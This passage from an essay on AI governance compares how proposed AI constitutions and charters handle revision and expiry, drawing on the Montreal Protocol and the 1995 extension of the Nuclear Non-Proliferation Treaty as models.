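The proposals handle revision differently. In Frazier's plan, the selected constitutions last two years, and then a new council keeps, amends or replaces them. A government testing center could also recall the council early if AI's abilities changed. In Stanger's plan, the charters of small AI systems expire unless the community's board renews them. Her example sets the term at three years. Beltoft and colleagues would mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open, and print the minority's wording beside the majority's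 so that the next drafters have an alternative ready.

Expiry dates make sense for technical rules, such as a threshold of computing power above which a developer must admit inspectors, because chips and methods improve. A simple majority should be able to renew these rules, so that a minority cannot block renewal to win concessions. A ban on dangerous development should continue by default, because if it could expire, a company could keep its plans ready and wait for a single failed vote. A right of appeal to a human should also continue by default, with regular reviews of which decisions it covers.

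The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is a useful model because only some changes to it need ratification. Its members can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers. The vote needs a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both rich and poor countries, and the new limits then bind every member without another ratification. Adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment, which members must ratify. An AI charter could similarly let its members adjust testing thresholds by vote but require ratification for new prohibitions.

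An expiry date can also give weaker parties a second chance to bargain. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years. In 1995 the countries without nuclear weapons agreed to extend it indefinitely, and in return the nuclear powers promised, among other things, to finish negotiating a test ban by 1996. They kept that promise, but the United States and China never ratified the test ban treaty, and the countries without nuclear weapons could no longer put pressure on them by threatening to withhold renewal.
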